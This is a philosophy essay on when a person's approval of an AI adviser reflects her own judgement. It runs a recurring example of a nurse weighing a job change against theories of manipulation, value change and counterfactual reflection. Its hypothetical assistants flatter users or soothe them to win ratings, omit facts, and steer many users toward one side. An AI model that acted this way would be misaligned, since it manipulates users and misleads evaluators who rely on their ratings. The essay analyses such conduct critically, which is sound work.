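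The three accounts often agree, but they come apart on some fairly ordinary kinds of influence.

| | Flattery | Selective but true evidence | Honest advocate whose side was picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | The words are open, but the reason for them may not be | Yes, if she can't easily find out what is missing | Only if nobody tells her how the side was picked |
| Bypasses reason | Partly | No | No |
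| Careless | Yes, if the adviser would flatter her whatever the facts | Depends on why the adviser left things out | About the choice of side, though not about the arguments |

Suppose the assistant tells the nurse that she is the best on her ward. She can see that this is praise, but not that the assistant praises everyone because praise raises its ratings. If we count this as hidden influence, we should probably also count much everyday tact, since people rarely say why they are being nice. The bypassing account doesn't give a clear answer either, because flattery makes people less inclined to check a claim but still leaves them able to. The carelessness account gives the clearest answer. If the assistant would say the same to a nurse whose colleagues often have to correct her mistakes, its praise gives neither nurse a reason to believe it.

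An assistant that selects its evidence might tell her about the pension and never mention that the clinic is hiring. Everything it says is true and relevant, and she reasons well from it. The bypassing account misses the problem because nothing has bypassed her reason. The hiddenness account does better because she doesn't know that something is missing. Whether the assistant was careless depends on why it left the clinic out. Any adviser has to leave things out, and an assistant that omitted the clinic because she had said she couldn't travel that far would be doing its job, but one that omitted it because nurses who hear about vacancies give lower ratings would be careless. A harder case is an adviser who sincerely believes that she should stay and keeps quiet about the clinic for her own good. This adviser cares very much that she has good reasons for staying, but gives her no chance to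 weigh the reasons for leaving. To count this adviser as careless, Klenk's account would have to require concern for the reasons on both sides, which seems a natural way to read it.

Now suppose a coin decides that the assistant will argue for staying, and the assistant argues honestly, as the agent did in Anthropic's trial with analysts. Lawyers also argue for sides they didn't choose, and nobody thinks a good lawyer subverts a judge's reflection, but the judge knows that this is a lawyer's job. If the nurse doesn't know about the coin, she may treat the recommendation itself as evidence, assuming that the assistant looked at her situation and concluded that she should stay. The arguments are as good as they would be from anyone else, but the recommendation isn't evidence that she should stay, because the coin chose it. Whether her preference is procedurally independent therefore depends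 on whether she relied on the arguments or the recommendation. Telling her about the coin would let her discount the recommendation and still weigh the arguments.

None of the accounts works alone, but for AI systems carelessness seems the best place to start. An investigator can test for it by changing the facts, without having to know what anyone was thinking, and it fits the way that training on ratings goes wrong. However, carelessness is a property of the influence rather than of the preference. An assistant trained purely to win ratings might mention the pension because nurses like hearing about pensions. The assistant would be careless, but the pension would be real, and a nurse who checked the figures and decided to stay would have made up her own mind. So finding a careless influence is a reason to look at what the person did with it. Hiddenness and bypassing matter most at that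 point, because they bear on whether she could have noticed the influence and whether it left her able to think about it.

By this standard, version A passes easily. Version B probably fails, because the soothing was unrelated to her prospects, she didn't know why she was getting it, and it made her less inclined to look elsewhere. In version C, the assistant did not manipulate her, and the hospital's rule is closer to coercion as Susser and colleagues define it. But if she came to like the assistant only because resenting it was tiring, the process happened without her knowledge and had nothing to do with how good the assistant was. Plum's case suggests that her preference then fails even without a manipulator. If she came to like the assistant because she found that it arranged her shifts well, her preference passes.

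### Legitimate and illegitimate value change

The test so far gives a yes-or-no answer, but Nora Ammann treats the matter as one of degree. Ammann's core claim in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* is that AI systems should neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate changes. Legitimacy here depends on how a change came about, not on whether the new values are good.

Ammann compares two people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects that the music has some value he can't yet hear. He spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts, and gradually learns to appreciate it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological coercion to make its members love it. Since both end up with the same love of jazz, any objection to Elsa's case has to be about the process. Ammann proposes that the difference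 is self-determination, meaning how far the person directs the change and remains able to slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up on jazz at any point, while the cult's methods took much of that ability away from Elsa.

A third person, Finley, has no particular view of jazz until a recommender system starts showing videos about it. A few weeks later, Finley is obsessed. Ammann finds this case ambiguous. Finley could have closed the app, and nobody used drugs or coercion. But Finley didn't set out to learn about jazz, the company's commercial interests shaped the recommendations, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use.

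Version B resembles Finley's case. The nurse sought advice and could have stopped writing to the assistant at any time during the year. But that freedom was of little use to her because she didn't realize that the exchanges were shaping her preferences. Each soothing message also made her less likely to want to stop, so she had less control over the process than it seemed.

But self-determination can't require people to seek out every change. In version A, the nurse had never thought about her pension until the assistant raised it, and this one fact changed her mind. Like Finley, she had no inkling of the change beforehand. The change is legitimate because she could check the figure and decide for herself how much it mattered. Ammann presents self-determination as a starting point that needs testing against cases from parenting and education.

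Ammann also claims that AI must not prevent legitimate changes. Ammann adapts the idea of value collapse from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. When people turn what they care about into an explicit measure, the measure directs their attention, and they become less likely to notice valuable things it leaves out. A student who watches her grade average may lose sight of the curiosity that brought her to the subject. An AI system can optimise for such a measure much harder than a person can. If someone asks an assistant to suggest a new hobby and it goes by the values he already has, it may never suggest one he could have learned to love.

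Most tests of influence would miss this, since they look for preferences that have changed. Suppose the nurse's assistant sorts job adverts by salary, hours and distance, because those were her priorities when she set it up. She stays on the ward for years and never sees the advert for a research post that would have interested her. The assistant has told her nothing false and hasn't tried to keep her there, but its filter is part of the reason her preference survived. Tomašev and colleagues simulated a similar trap, in which an assistant draws people back to their old values. Procedural independence should therefore apply to how people keep their preferences as well as how they acquire them.

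### Questions and rhetoric

If AI advisers will inevitably affect what people think, it helps to have an example of influence that leaves a person's judgement her own. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) offers Socratic questioning as one. Koralus contrasts it with rhetoric, which changes people's views to serve some practical aim, regardless of whether this helps them find the truth. That disregard is close to what Klenk means by carelessness. Koralus thinks social media platforms have largely automated this kind of rhetoric.

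A question can work differently, as a well-known puzzle shows. Suppose someone thinks that knowledge is justified true belief, and we ask her about a man who looks at his watch at noon, sees that it shows noon, and doesn't realise that it has stopped. His belief is true, and looking at a watch is normally a good justification, but most people conclude that he doesn't know what time it is. She is likely to give up her definition. If she does, she will have used her own judgment, even though somebody else supplied the question, and it would have made no difference if she had thought of it herself.

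An assistant could help the nurse in this way by asking whether she would apply for her present job if she didn't already have it. But an assistant could also steer her with questions. "Who will look after your patients if you go?" may be a fair question, but an assistant could ask it after every bad shift and never ask who is looking after her. Koralus recognises this problem and says that a sophist can look much like a philosopher. The difference is that the philosopher is trying to help the other person reach a judgement that would stand up to an appropriate range of further questions. Koralus calls this state erotetic equilibrium, from the Greek word for questioning.

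In another of Koralus's examples, a man in a hurry usually orders fish and vegetables from the nearest good restaurant, which is also what he would choose if he thought about it at length. One day the delivery app shows him a large notice about what is most popular in his area. He worries about missing out and orders that instead. The notice gave him information, but it led him to choose for a reason he would not have stood by.

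No one can consider every question, and Koralus doesn't think people should try. Someone enjoying dinner with friends needn't ask whether another table has even better company. The standard therefore depends on which questions are appropriate. Koralus leaves this to communities that seek the truth about a subject and develop their sense of what to ask over time. Experienced nurses, for example, could probably draw up a decent list of questions for a nurse who is thinking of leaving.

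Koralus's model for an AI adviser is a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure students face the main questions but doesn't try to convert them. Students often can't tell what the tutor thinks, and some end up disagreeing. This suggests a rough check on the nurse's AI assistant. If it helps nurses to think, those with young children, large pensions or bad backs should reach different conclusions. If nearly all of them decide to stay whatever their circumstances, it probably isn't acting as a tutor.

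### A legal relative

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act contains a ban that resembles this test and has applied since February 2025. It covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. European Commission guidelines published that month treat lawful persuasion as outside the ban.

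The law's requirement that the decision be impaired roughly matches premise 4, and its requirement that the person would otherwise have decided differently is a causal claim like premise 3. The law covers effects as well as aims, so a developer can't escape it just by showing that it never meant to distort anyone's behaviour. But "purposefully manipulative" is hard to apply to version B, where the assistant learned to soothe people because they rewarded it for doing so.

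Dworkin's condition does not require significant harm, as the ban in Article 5 does. If staying left the nurse only slightly worse off, or no worse off, the ban would not apply, however thoroughly the assistant had undermined her judgement. Susser and colleagues argue in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) that the deeper harm of manipulation is to autonomy, beyond any money people lose. A legislator could agree and still want to penalise only significant harm, since courts can't examine every chatbot that flatters its users. A company therefore can't infer from its compliance with Article 5 that its users endorse what its product does to them.

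### Does the test need a theory of good influence?

A common complaint about theories of this kind is that they assume what they should explain. They exclude influences that subvert reflection, but we then need a theory of which influences those are. Killmister makes this complaint about several of them. She notes that Christman's theory excludes manipulation without explaining what counts as manipulation, and argues that Mele's conditions exclude far too much.

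Her argument against Mele concerns children. Parents and teachers instil respect for evidence and reasons before a child can assess it, and an adult who has fully absorbed it can't simply decide to drop it. The adult may later endorse it, but only by using the attitudes that parents and teachers instilled. Under Mele's conditions, the foundations of the adult's capacity for self-control are therefore not autonomous. Something must be wrong with these conditions if the education people need to meet them counts as undermining autonomy.

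One reply is that some early influences help people question those same influences, while others prevent it. A child who learns to ask for evidence can later ask for evidence for what her teachers told her. Mele's own example of indoctrination is a child whose parents describe in vivid detail the hell that awaits anyone who doubts God's existence. That upbringing punishes the child for examining it. The soothing in version B is much milder than threats of hell, but it also discouraged the nurse from examining its influence on her, whereas telling her about the pension gave her something to look up.

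This reply gives up some of Dworkin's neutrality because it treats the ability to question as valuable, and people who prize obedience or faith may object. I think the loss is acceptable here, because calling approval a judgement already assumes that the person could have judged otherwise. A test for endorsement can therefore hardly be neutral about whether she was able to ask questions.

The test also requires less agreement than the complaint suggests. People who disagree about whether the nurse should leave can still agree that her adviser shouldn't invent facts about the clinic or choose words for their effect on its own ratings. They will disagree about some methods, such as showing a smoker photographs of diseased lungs, and the test alone can't settle those cases. An evaluator who finds that an influence subverted someone's reflection should therefore state the standard used.

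### Fair conversations in an unfair pattern

Another objection is that the test is applied to one person at a time. Suppose 10,000 nurses are thinking of leaving, and an honest assistant argues one side to each. If it argues for staying, 60% stay, and if it argues for leaving, 40% stay. If it flips a separate coin for each nurse, about 5,000 will hear each side and about 5,000 will stay. If it flips one coin for everybody, either 6,000 or 4,000 will stay. A nurse who hears the case for staying has the same conversation under both arrangements. So if the conversation doesn't subvert her reflection under one arrangement, it is hard to see how it could under the other.

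If a hospital chain that always wants its staff to stay replaces the single coin, about 1,000 more nurses stay than would have with separate coins. Each can give good reasons for her decision, and nobody can identify the extra 1,000. Yet the chain has shifted a whole profession's decisions in its own favour, and it could point to thousands of sincere, well-informed nurses who approve.

Koralus's discussion of personalised influence explains why such a pattern is hard to detect. People can argue in public about a warning label that everyone sees, but they have no shared experience to criticise if an AI system nudges each of them differently and in private. The nurses in this case hear similar arguments, but each hears them alone and may think that the assistant based its advice on her situation and would have told someone else to leave.

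A defender of the test could say that the nurses' preferences are their own, and that the pattern is a problem of power or fairness. That seems partly right. It would be insulting to tell a nurse who has checked her pension and thought the matter over that she hasn't made up her own mind, merely because thousands of others heard the same argument. But the pattern can also affect her reflection. People often test advice by asking colleagues, and if hers all use the same assistant, their agreement is not the independent check she takes it for. Those conversations are also part of how she formed her preference.

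The evaluator should therefore look at the assistant's policy as well as its transcripts. Counting how often the assistant argues for each side, particularly with nurses who have strong reasons to leave, would reveal that it never argues for leaving. Reading honest conversations one at a time would not reveal this, however many the evaluator read.

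## Counterfactual reflection: whether the person would still accept it

Counterfactual reflection tests whether a person still accepts her preference once she knows its history. For example, someone could tell the nurse that the assistant gives everyone who asks arguments for staying in their job. She might start reading job adverts again, or she might say that the arguments were good and she is happy where she is. Few people actually do this, so the test usually concerns what they would say if they did. John Christman gave the test its best-known form in 1991 and has revised it since.

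### From the process to the result

Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, sets out Christman's original conditions. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

- she did not resist its development when she attended to the process, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it;
- her lack of resistance did not, or would not, come from factors that inhibit self-reflection; and
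- her reflection on the process is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

The second half of the first condition matters most in practice, because people seldom pay attention to how their desires form. The nurse in version B knew that she felt better after writing to the assistant. If she had attended to the process, she would have noticed that the assistant promised a better month after every bad shift, whatever she had written. If she would then have discounted the reassurance, or called the clinic to compare, her wish to stay fails the test.

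The second condition deals with the hypnotist, who could implant a desire and make the person completely calm about having it. More ordinarily, if the nurse wrote to the assistant at the end of night shifts, she may have been too tired to resist anything. The third condition would exclude a nurse who tells herself that she is staying for her patients when she is really afraid of interviews, though it doesn't demand brilliant reasoning. Mele points out that this condition covers only reflection on how the desire developed, so someone could meet it and be quite irrational now. Christman told Mele privately that he also wanted to require minimal rationality in the present.

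A bigger problem is that people can resent how they came to want something and still be glad they want it. Suppose a boy's parents made him practise the piano every day, and he fought them for years. Under the 1991 conditions, his adult love of the piano isn't autonomous, which seems wrong if he now plays for pleasure every evening. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection of this kind.

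Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, accepts that his first formulation was too limited. His revised view considers how the person would regard the trait itself, given its history. Someone may think his upbringing was too restrictive and still accept the character it gave him. But a revolutionary might discover that she is devoted to the cause only because she was kidnapped and tortured years ago, a memory she had suppressed. If the discovery would make her disown her devotion, her autonomy is in doubt.

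The revision solves the pianist's problem, but an evaluator studying approval of an AI system has to apply the test twice, once to the preference the AI produced and once to the approval of the AI. Only the second result can count in favour of the influence, because a person can keep a preference while disapproving of the influence behind it. The pianist's love of the piano passes the test, yet he doesn't approve of what his parents did. The nurse could likewise learn about the soothing, keep her wish to stay, and think badly of the assistant.

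### What the 2009 version requires

*Autonomous by default* (Quante 2012) quotes the fuller version from Christman's 2009 book, which has five conditions. Two concern competence. The person must be able to form effective intentions based on the characteristic in question and must have a general capacity to reflect critically on it. The other three concern authenticity. She would not feel alienated from the characteristic if she reflected on it critically in a sustained way, over a variety of conditions and given an adequate description of its history, and no distorting factors would constrain that reflection.

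The requirement of "a variety of conditions" rules out a verdict that depends on the moment. If the nurse would accept her wish to stay when she reflects on a quiet Sunday but reject it after every night shift, it isn't clear that she accepts it. The history must also be "adequately described". For example, "You talked things over with an assistant and felt better" is true of version B, but it leaves out what she would need to know to judge it.

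Alienation is stronger than disappointment. Christman describes it as a negative feeling about the trait, a sense that it constrains the person like an external force, and a need to reject it and resist its effects. He requires that the person not be alienated, rather than that she wholeheartedly endorse the trait, because requiring endorsement would disqualify too many people. Most of us have traits we regard with a sort of ironic acceptance, and they are still ours. He also thinks Gerald Dworkin requires too little, namely only the capacity to reflect. Someone who could reflect but never does, and who would be appalled if she did, isn't autonomous in that respect.

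Without the last condition, that reflection be free of distorting factors, a cult member could pass the test by reflecting in exactly the way the cult had taught him. Christman's distorting factors include drugs that prevent concentration, intimidation that keeps a person from considering other ideas, and an education that leaves little opportunity to raise questions.

Quante finds the threshold unclear. Christman sometimes writes of alienation and sometimes of deep alienation, which leaves a person unable to present even a minimally settled self to others. Nearly everyone passes if only deep alienation counts, but if any alienation counts, the test is nearly as demanding as the one it replaced. This ambiguity is a problem for AI products, since hardly anyone will have an identity crisis over a rating. Christman wrote the 2009 conditions for basic values and commitments, so applying them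 to a thumbs-up goes beyond their intended use. A lower threshold seems sensible for approval. It would be enough to count against the nurse's rating that she would withdraw it if she learned how the assistant had won it.

According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Politics of Persons*, Christman doesn't require a person to have a range of other options or to be psychologically able to revise her commitments. So the nurse in version C could pass his test even if she had no other way to get shifts, as long as she had thought about the hospital's rule and didn't mind how it had changed her tastes.

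### Adding facts about the options

Unlike Christman's test, which gives people the history of their desire, an older family of tests gives them better information about what they are choosing. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt described a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person brings the relevant facts to mind vividly, repeatedly and at the right moments. A desire is rational if it survives this. Brandt wanted only the facts to affect the desire, so he excluded prestige, rewards, evaluative language and artificially induced moods. The soothing in version B was rather like this procedure without the facts, since the assistant reached the nurse repeatedly, when she was thinking of leaving, and changed her mood.

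*Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (Philosophy Etc, 2007) quotes a passage in which Peter Railton imagines A+, a version of an actual person, A, with the same psychology but complete and vivid knowledge and no defects of instrumental reasoning. Railton's test asks what A+ would want A to want in A's actual circumstances, rather than what A+ wants for himself, because the two need different things. A fully informed nurse has no reason to ring the clinic about its hours, since she already knows them, but she might well want her uninformed self to ring.

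Giving informed desires more authority than actual ones needs a justification. David Enoch argues that idealising makes sense only if there is already a right answer to find, just as we charge a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that information gives people a more accurate idea of what an option would be like for them, just as cleansing their palates between flavours helps people at an ice-cream tasting judge each one. On this account, an evaluator may tell the nurse what a night at the clinic is like, because that improves her understanding of the choice, but may not feed her facts just until she gives the answer the evaluator hoped for.

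Brandt and Railton asked what is rational or good for people, which is not quite the same as asking whether a person's approval is their own judgement. A nurse could knowingly endorse advice that is bad for her. Much of what goes wrong in version B is a lack of information, which makes their tests appealing here, but there are two well-known reasons to be cautious about borrowing them.

Anita Superson argues in *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests* (2005) that conditions such as full information and freedom from psychosis do not rule out deformed desires, such as the slavish desires some women form under oppression. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Moral Psychology* (2009), such desires typically form in response to unjust conditions, mainly benefit others when satisfied, and involve some deception about what the person wants or what is good for her.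 But the deception need not concern any fact that a full-information test would supply. A wife who always puts her husband's preferences first may know exactly which jobs she could get and what she would earn. She doesn't apply because she thinks her own interests count for less, and facts about jobs won't change that belief.

To fix this, Superson adds a Kantian condition that a person who appreciated her equal worth would find it irrational to adopt such desires. This rules out the wife's desires, but it also builds a value into the test. *Dupes of Patriarchy* objects that a woman's choice can be related to deformed desires in six ways, so observers can't easily tell from the choice whether such a desire moved her. Andrea Westlund's alternative, described in the encyclopedia, looks at how the person responds to challenges. A deferential wife fails this test if she can only repeat pat answers,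 but an anti-feminist who defers to her husband for religious reasons passes if she engages seriously with people who question those reasons, even if we find them poor.

Version B can illustrate Superson's point on a small scale. Suppose a year of hearing how much her patients need her has taught the nurse to treat her own exhaustion as unimportant. Even if she knew every fact about the clinic, including that she would sleep properly there, she might still stay where she is. Under Christman's test, she would at least learn where that attitude came from, but under the informed-desire tests she would learn this only if it counted as a relevant fact.

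### The stranger who knows everything

The other reason for caution comes from Connie Rosati. Norlin (1995), reviewing her work, describes two arguments against letting a fully informed self decide what is good for someone. One is that the person may not care what that self wants. For example, a tactless woman may not appreciate how much she hurts her friends when she lists their faults. Her informed self would need empathy that the actual woman lacks in order to appreciate this. That self would want her to be kinder, but she may care no more about this than someone who hates chocolate would care about a chocolate-loving double's advice to order chocolate pie.

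Rosati also doubts that such an adviser is possible. Unlike comparing liquorice ice cream with peach, comparing a life of close attention to others with a life of cheerful obtuseness may require becoming a different person, because each life takes a certain sensibility to appreciate. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she might have no settled character from which to prefer either. Norlin thinks this shows only that the adviser is hard to imagine. He also points out that neither argument applies to more modest views, on which a person needs to know only as much as she can.

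In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu responds to the related complaint that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motives even though her ideals may conflict with them. He begins by counting personal ideals among her motives. That seems right for the nurse. If one of her ideals is to make up her own mind, she already has a reason to care what she would say about the soothing.

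*On the limits of idealized values* argues that hypothetical selves can't tell anyone what to value unless the person chooses to let them. If a company told the nurse "your fully informed self would approve of us," it would be offering her the opinion of someone it had made up. Norlin's modest version is safer. The evaluator should use information that the actual nurse can understand and check, and should ask her instead of modelling her wherever possible.

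### When the AI has shaped the standards too

In version B, the nurse will judge the soothing with a mind that the assistant has had a year to influence. The difficulty is easier to assess as an argument:

1. Approval passes the test if the person would keep it after reflecting on how she came to have it.
2. When she reflects, she relies on standards, such as what she counts as a good reason to leave a job, and on habits, such as which questions she asks and when she stops.
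3. The AI system that shaped her approval may have shaped those standards and habits as well.
4. If it shaped them in the approval's favour, she would keep her approval even if she would have rejected it by standards the system had not influenced.
5. In that case, her keeping it is little evidence that it is her own judgement.
6. So a pass is good evidence only if there is some reason to think that the system did not shape her reflection in this way.

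Suppose the assistant kindly told the nurse she was overthinking things whenever she began listing the drawbacks of her ward. After a year, she believes it. When an evaluator shows her the transcripts and asks what she thinks of them, she reads two pages, decides she is overthinking again, and confirms her top mark. Like Friedman's obedient wife, she is judging the influence by standards she got from it.

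Killmister's point about upbringing applies here too, since parents and teachers shaped the nurse's standards long before any assistant did. But premise 4 is about standards that favour the thing being judged. Most adults got their standards from many people who disagreed with each other and mostly had no stake in the question. The nurse can compare her mother's views on hard work with her tutor's views on evidence, and neither of them stood to gain from her approving of an assistant. She loses this protection when an assistant supplies both the conclusion and the standard for judging it. The worry therefore grows with how much of her thinking she does with one system, and it is slight for someone who uses an assistant twice a month to fix spreadsheets.

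Christman's last condition is supposed to exclude such cases, but it covers only factors that "guarantee" a particular result, and a habit of not overthinking only makes a result more likely. If we broaden the condition to include anything that biases reflection, we have to say which influences bias it and which improve it. This raises the question of procedural independence again, now about the nurse's standards instead of her preference.

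Quante raises a dilemma that makes this problem worse. An outsider who works out what a person would conclude must use either her standards or some general ones. The assistant may have shaped her standards, but if he uses general ones to avoid that influence, his conclusion may have little to do with her.

### Four ways to get some independence

An evaluator could compare the nurse's acceptance with standards she set earlier. Suppose she wrote down, before she ever used the assistant, what would make her leave. The assistant could not have influenced those standards. But she didn't know about the pension then, and people learn things in a year. It may be better to use her earlier views to judge the assistant's method than to judge the conclusion. She could have said in advance whether she wanted advice from something that says whatever gets a good rating, and new facts about pensions wouldn't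 change her answer. Even so, people are bad at predicting what they will want when they are miserable at six in the morning, and she might now say, with some justification, that she had been too strict.

Time away from the assistant would let temporary effects wear off. In the experiment on value priorities, the shift had gone by the next task, so even a short break would have changed the verdict. During a month without the assistant, the nurse might also go back to grumbling to colleagues, which is a form of reflection. But changes in standards may last, as Elster's addicts and labourers show, and a preference that survives the break may be sound or deeply entrenched. The break also does little if the nurse spends it using a rival product trained on the same kind of ratings.

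Opposing advisers can raise the questions she has stopped asking. One might make the best case for the clinic and another for the ward, and each could criticise the other. This helps if the assistant left things out. It helps less if she believes whichever adviser seems calmer and kinder, because a year of soothing would have taught her to judge that way. If both advisers are AI systems from the same developer, they may also share its blind spots, and the more eloquent one might persuade her regardless of merit.

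Of the four replies, disclosing the history is the closest to Christman's test and the only one that tells the nurse what happened. But she must still interpret the disclosure, and because she believes she overthinks everything, she will dismiss it.

The methods have different weaknesses, so they are more useful together. If the nurse's earlier notes, her view after a month away and her reaction to the transcripts all point towards approval, the assistant's influence could explain this only if it had corrupted several different sources of evidence. If they conflict, the evaluator knows what to investigate further. Even together, the methods don't make the test work for people who have used one AI adviser since childhood. They have no earlier standpoint, and after time away they may find few independent views to return to.

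### Fluent reasons for choices nobody made

All these methods end with a person explaining what she thinks, and a good explanation is very persuasive. The Swedish psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed how little it can prove in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005). They asked 120 people to look at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and choose the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials, they then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

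People noticed 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% when the count included everyone who later claimed to have suspected something. The rest gave reasons for choosing a face they had turned down seconds earlier. Some cited details, such as earrings, that appeared only in the photograph they had rejected. Their explanations were about as specific, emotional and confident as those for real choices.

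If everyone can explain a real choice, and people accept and explain 87% of swapped ones, then an explanation multiplies the odds that the choice was real by 1/0.87, or about 1.15. This raises a 50% probability to about 53%.

The effect extends beyond trivial choices between strangers' faces to moral opinions, although the nurse would still notice if someone told her she had resigned. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg gave 160 people a questionnaire that secretly reversed two of the statements they had just rated. When participants read the statements aloud and discussed their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversed position, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original answer on at least one statement.

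Another experiment suggests that explaining an answer can itself affect a person's attitudes. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Hall, Johansson and colleagues altered some of the answers that 140 people gave to political questions. Participants corrected about half of the changes. Their attitudes moved towards the false answers and were still shifted a week later. The effect was considerably larger among participants the researchers had asked for supporting arguments.

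This doesn't mean that people usually invent their reasons. Someone who explains a choice she actually made may be giving her real reasons, and someone who defends a swapped photograph may by then really like it. But the nurse's fluent defence of her top mark is weak evidence of endorsement, since she could probably have produced one whether or not she endorsed it. Given the political experiment, an evaluator who asks her to justify her rating before telling her about the soothing may also make her less likely to change it, so the disclosure should come first.

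Westlund's approach works a little better here than simply asking for reasons, because answering an unexpected challenge is harder than explaining a choice. Someone could ask the nurse who says she stays for her patients whether she would still stay if they were moving to another ward. If she has no answer, or gives the same answer to every challenge, her reasons probably aren't what keeps her there.

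### What to tell the nurse

In version B, an adequate description of the history would include at least that the developer trained the assistant on users' ratings, that soothing replies earned higher ratings, that the assistant reassured her after every bad shift regardless of what she had told it, and that it never mentioned the clinic. She should also learn that it is unclear whether she would have stayed in her job anyway, and that nobody set out to keep her there, because a story about a plot would be as misleading as saying nothing.

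The assistant shouldn't be the one to tell the nurse, because it might soothe her while explaining that it had soothed her before. The developer knows most about the training but has an interest in her approval. The hospital, which wants her to stay, and the clinic's recruiter, who wants her to leave, also have a stake in her decision. A union representative or an outside auditor would be better, though a union may have its own views about AI on the wards. Whoever tells her, she should have her own transcripts so that she can check the account.

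Then the evaluator has to ask about the job and the assistant separately.

| What she might say | Her wish to stay | Her approval of the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| "If I'd known, I would have applied to the clinic." | Counts against it | Counts against it |
| "It should have told me about the clinic. I've rung them now, and I'm staying." | Supports it | Counts against it |
| "I could tell it was buttering me up. I wanted cheering up, and I talked the job over with my sister." | Supports it, if the sister agrees that they talked | Supports it |
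| "My patients need me, and next month will be better." | Little evidence | Little evidence |
| "I never want to touch that thing again." | Little evidence | Counts against it, unless she objects only to its being an AI |

The second answer is probably common, and a developer could easily misreport it. The nurse has confirmed the decision that the assistant encouraged, so her answer would count as a success in a survey whose only question was "Are you happy with your decision?" In the fourth answer, she repeats the assistant's message. Her answer may be sincere and even true, but she isn't responding to anything she has just heard.

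In version A, she would be told that the assistant brought up the pension and that she might not have thought of it otherwise. This probably wouldn't trouble her. If the pension office confirms the figure, she has good reason to stand by her decision and to keep thinking well of the assistant.

### Rejection can mislead as well

But she might still be troubled. Some people dislike the idea of a machine influencing an important decision, and they may reject a sound conclusion because of its source. When Cheng and colleagues labelled replies as AI-written, people thought less of the replies but were no less swayed by them. A nurse who learns about the AI's role may therefore lower her rating for reasons unrelated to how it treated her.

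Anger can do the same. People tend to push back when they feel that someone has limited their freedom, which psychologists call reactance. If a colleague tells the nurse in version A, "The computer talked you into staying," she may resign to prove that it didn't, and lose the pension that the assistant had described correctly.

Reflection can also damage an attitude that was sound. Christman imagines a woman who tells her partner at breakfast that she has been reconsidering the value of their relationship. Even if she has decided that she is more committed than ever, the relationship has changed, and questioning one's own attitude can change it in the same way. He also discusses Jude in Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, who is in love with his cousin Sue but tells himself, on reflection, that he feels only a friend's concern. His upbringing has taught him to disown, when he reflects, the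 feeling that is most his own. A nurse from a family that despises dependence might likewise disown a comfort that helped her through a bad winter.

One way to interpret a rejection is to ask whether the person would have accepted the same content from a different source. If the nurse would have accepted the pension figure from a colleague, she does not object to the figure itself. Her rejection may still be reasonable if she had relied on the assistant's recommendation rather than its arguments, because the source was then most of her evidence. In version B, she had little evidence besides the source, so if she discards the reassurance on learning why she got it, she loses nothing that a colleague could have confirmed. The evaluator should also ask again after a few weeks, when the annoyance has passed, just as they should recheck a favourable answer after time away.

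Neither kind of error entitles anyone to overrule her. Christman distinguishes a person's authority to speak for herself from her expertise about her own mind. The psychology of self-knowledge gives us good reason to doubt that expertise, but her authority to speak for herself doesn't depend on it. Quante similarly recommends treating people as autonomous by default and questioning their autonomy only when there is a specific reason to. If the nurse decides to leave after reading the transcripts, the hospital has to accept her resignation, even if the evaluator suspects she is mostly angry about having confided in a machine.

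## Capability conditions: whether the person could refuse

The nurse can hardly use her right to resign if she has no savings and no other hospital is within reach. If she stays in those circumstances, we learn little about what she thinks of her job. Economists and philosophers use the word capability for a real freedom to do or be something, as opposed to one that exists only in the rules.

The idea of capability comes from Amartya Sen, who argued in 1985, as *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) summarises it, that what makes people well off is what they are able to do rather than what they have. Whether a resource gives someone a capability depends on personal "conversion factors" such as health and literacy, social ones such as custom and who holds power over them, and environmental ones such as distance. Someone who lives six hours from the nearest clinic may have a right to treatment but be unable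 to get it. Similarly, a hospital's handbook might state that nobody has to use the AI assistant because staff can book shifts by phone. If the phone line is open only while the night staff are asleep, a nurse on nights has the right to refuse the assistant but not the capability.

### Four conditions for accepting guidance

The philosopher Joseph Raz made a similar idea part of autonomy itself. In *The Morality of Freedom*, he argues that autonomy requires appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence (summarised in Davradou and Wood, 2000, *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics*). He illustrated the need for adequate options with a man who has fallen into a pit. The man has enough food to survive, but he can decide only such things as when to eat and whether to scratch his left ear, so he has no say in how his life goes.

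Independence means freedom from coercion and manipulation, and the test of procedural independence already covers the second of these. Raz's other two conditions concern the position a person is in when she accepts something. For AI guidance, each divides naturally into two. Mental abilities include understanding what one is accepting and being able to tell good advice from bad. Options have to last, because people take an assistant's advice for months, and someone who could easily do without it in January may depend on it by December. This gives four conditions:

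- She has usable alternatives to the guidance, at a cost she can bear.
- She understands what is at stake in accepting it.
- She has enough unaided skill to judge the advice.
- She can change her mind later.

"Unaided" means without the assistant whose advice she is judging, so she may still ask a colleague or look something up. Judging advice usually takes less skill than producing it, just as a diner who can't cook can tell that the soup is too salty.

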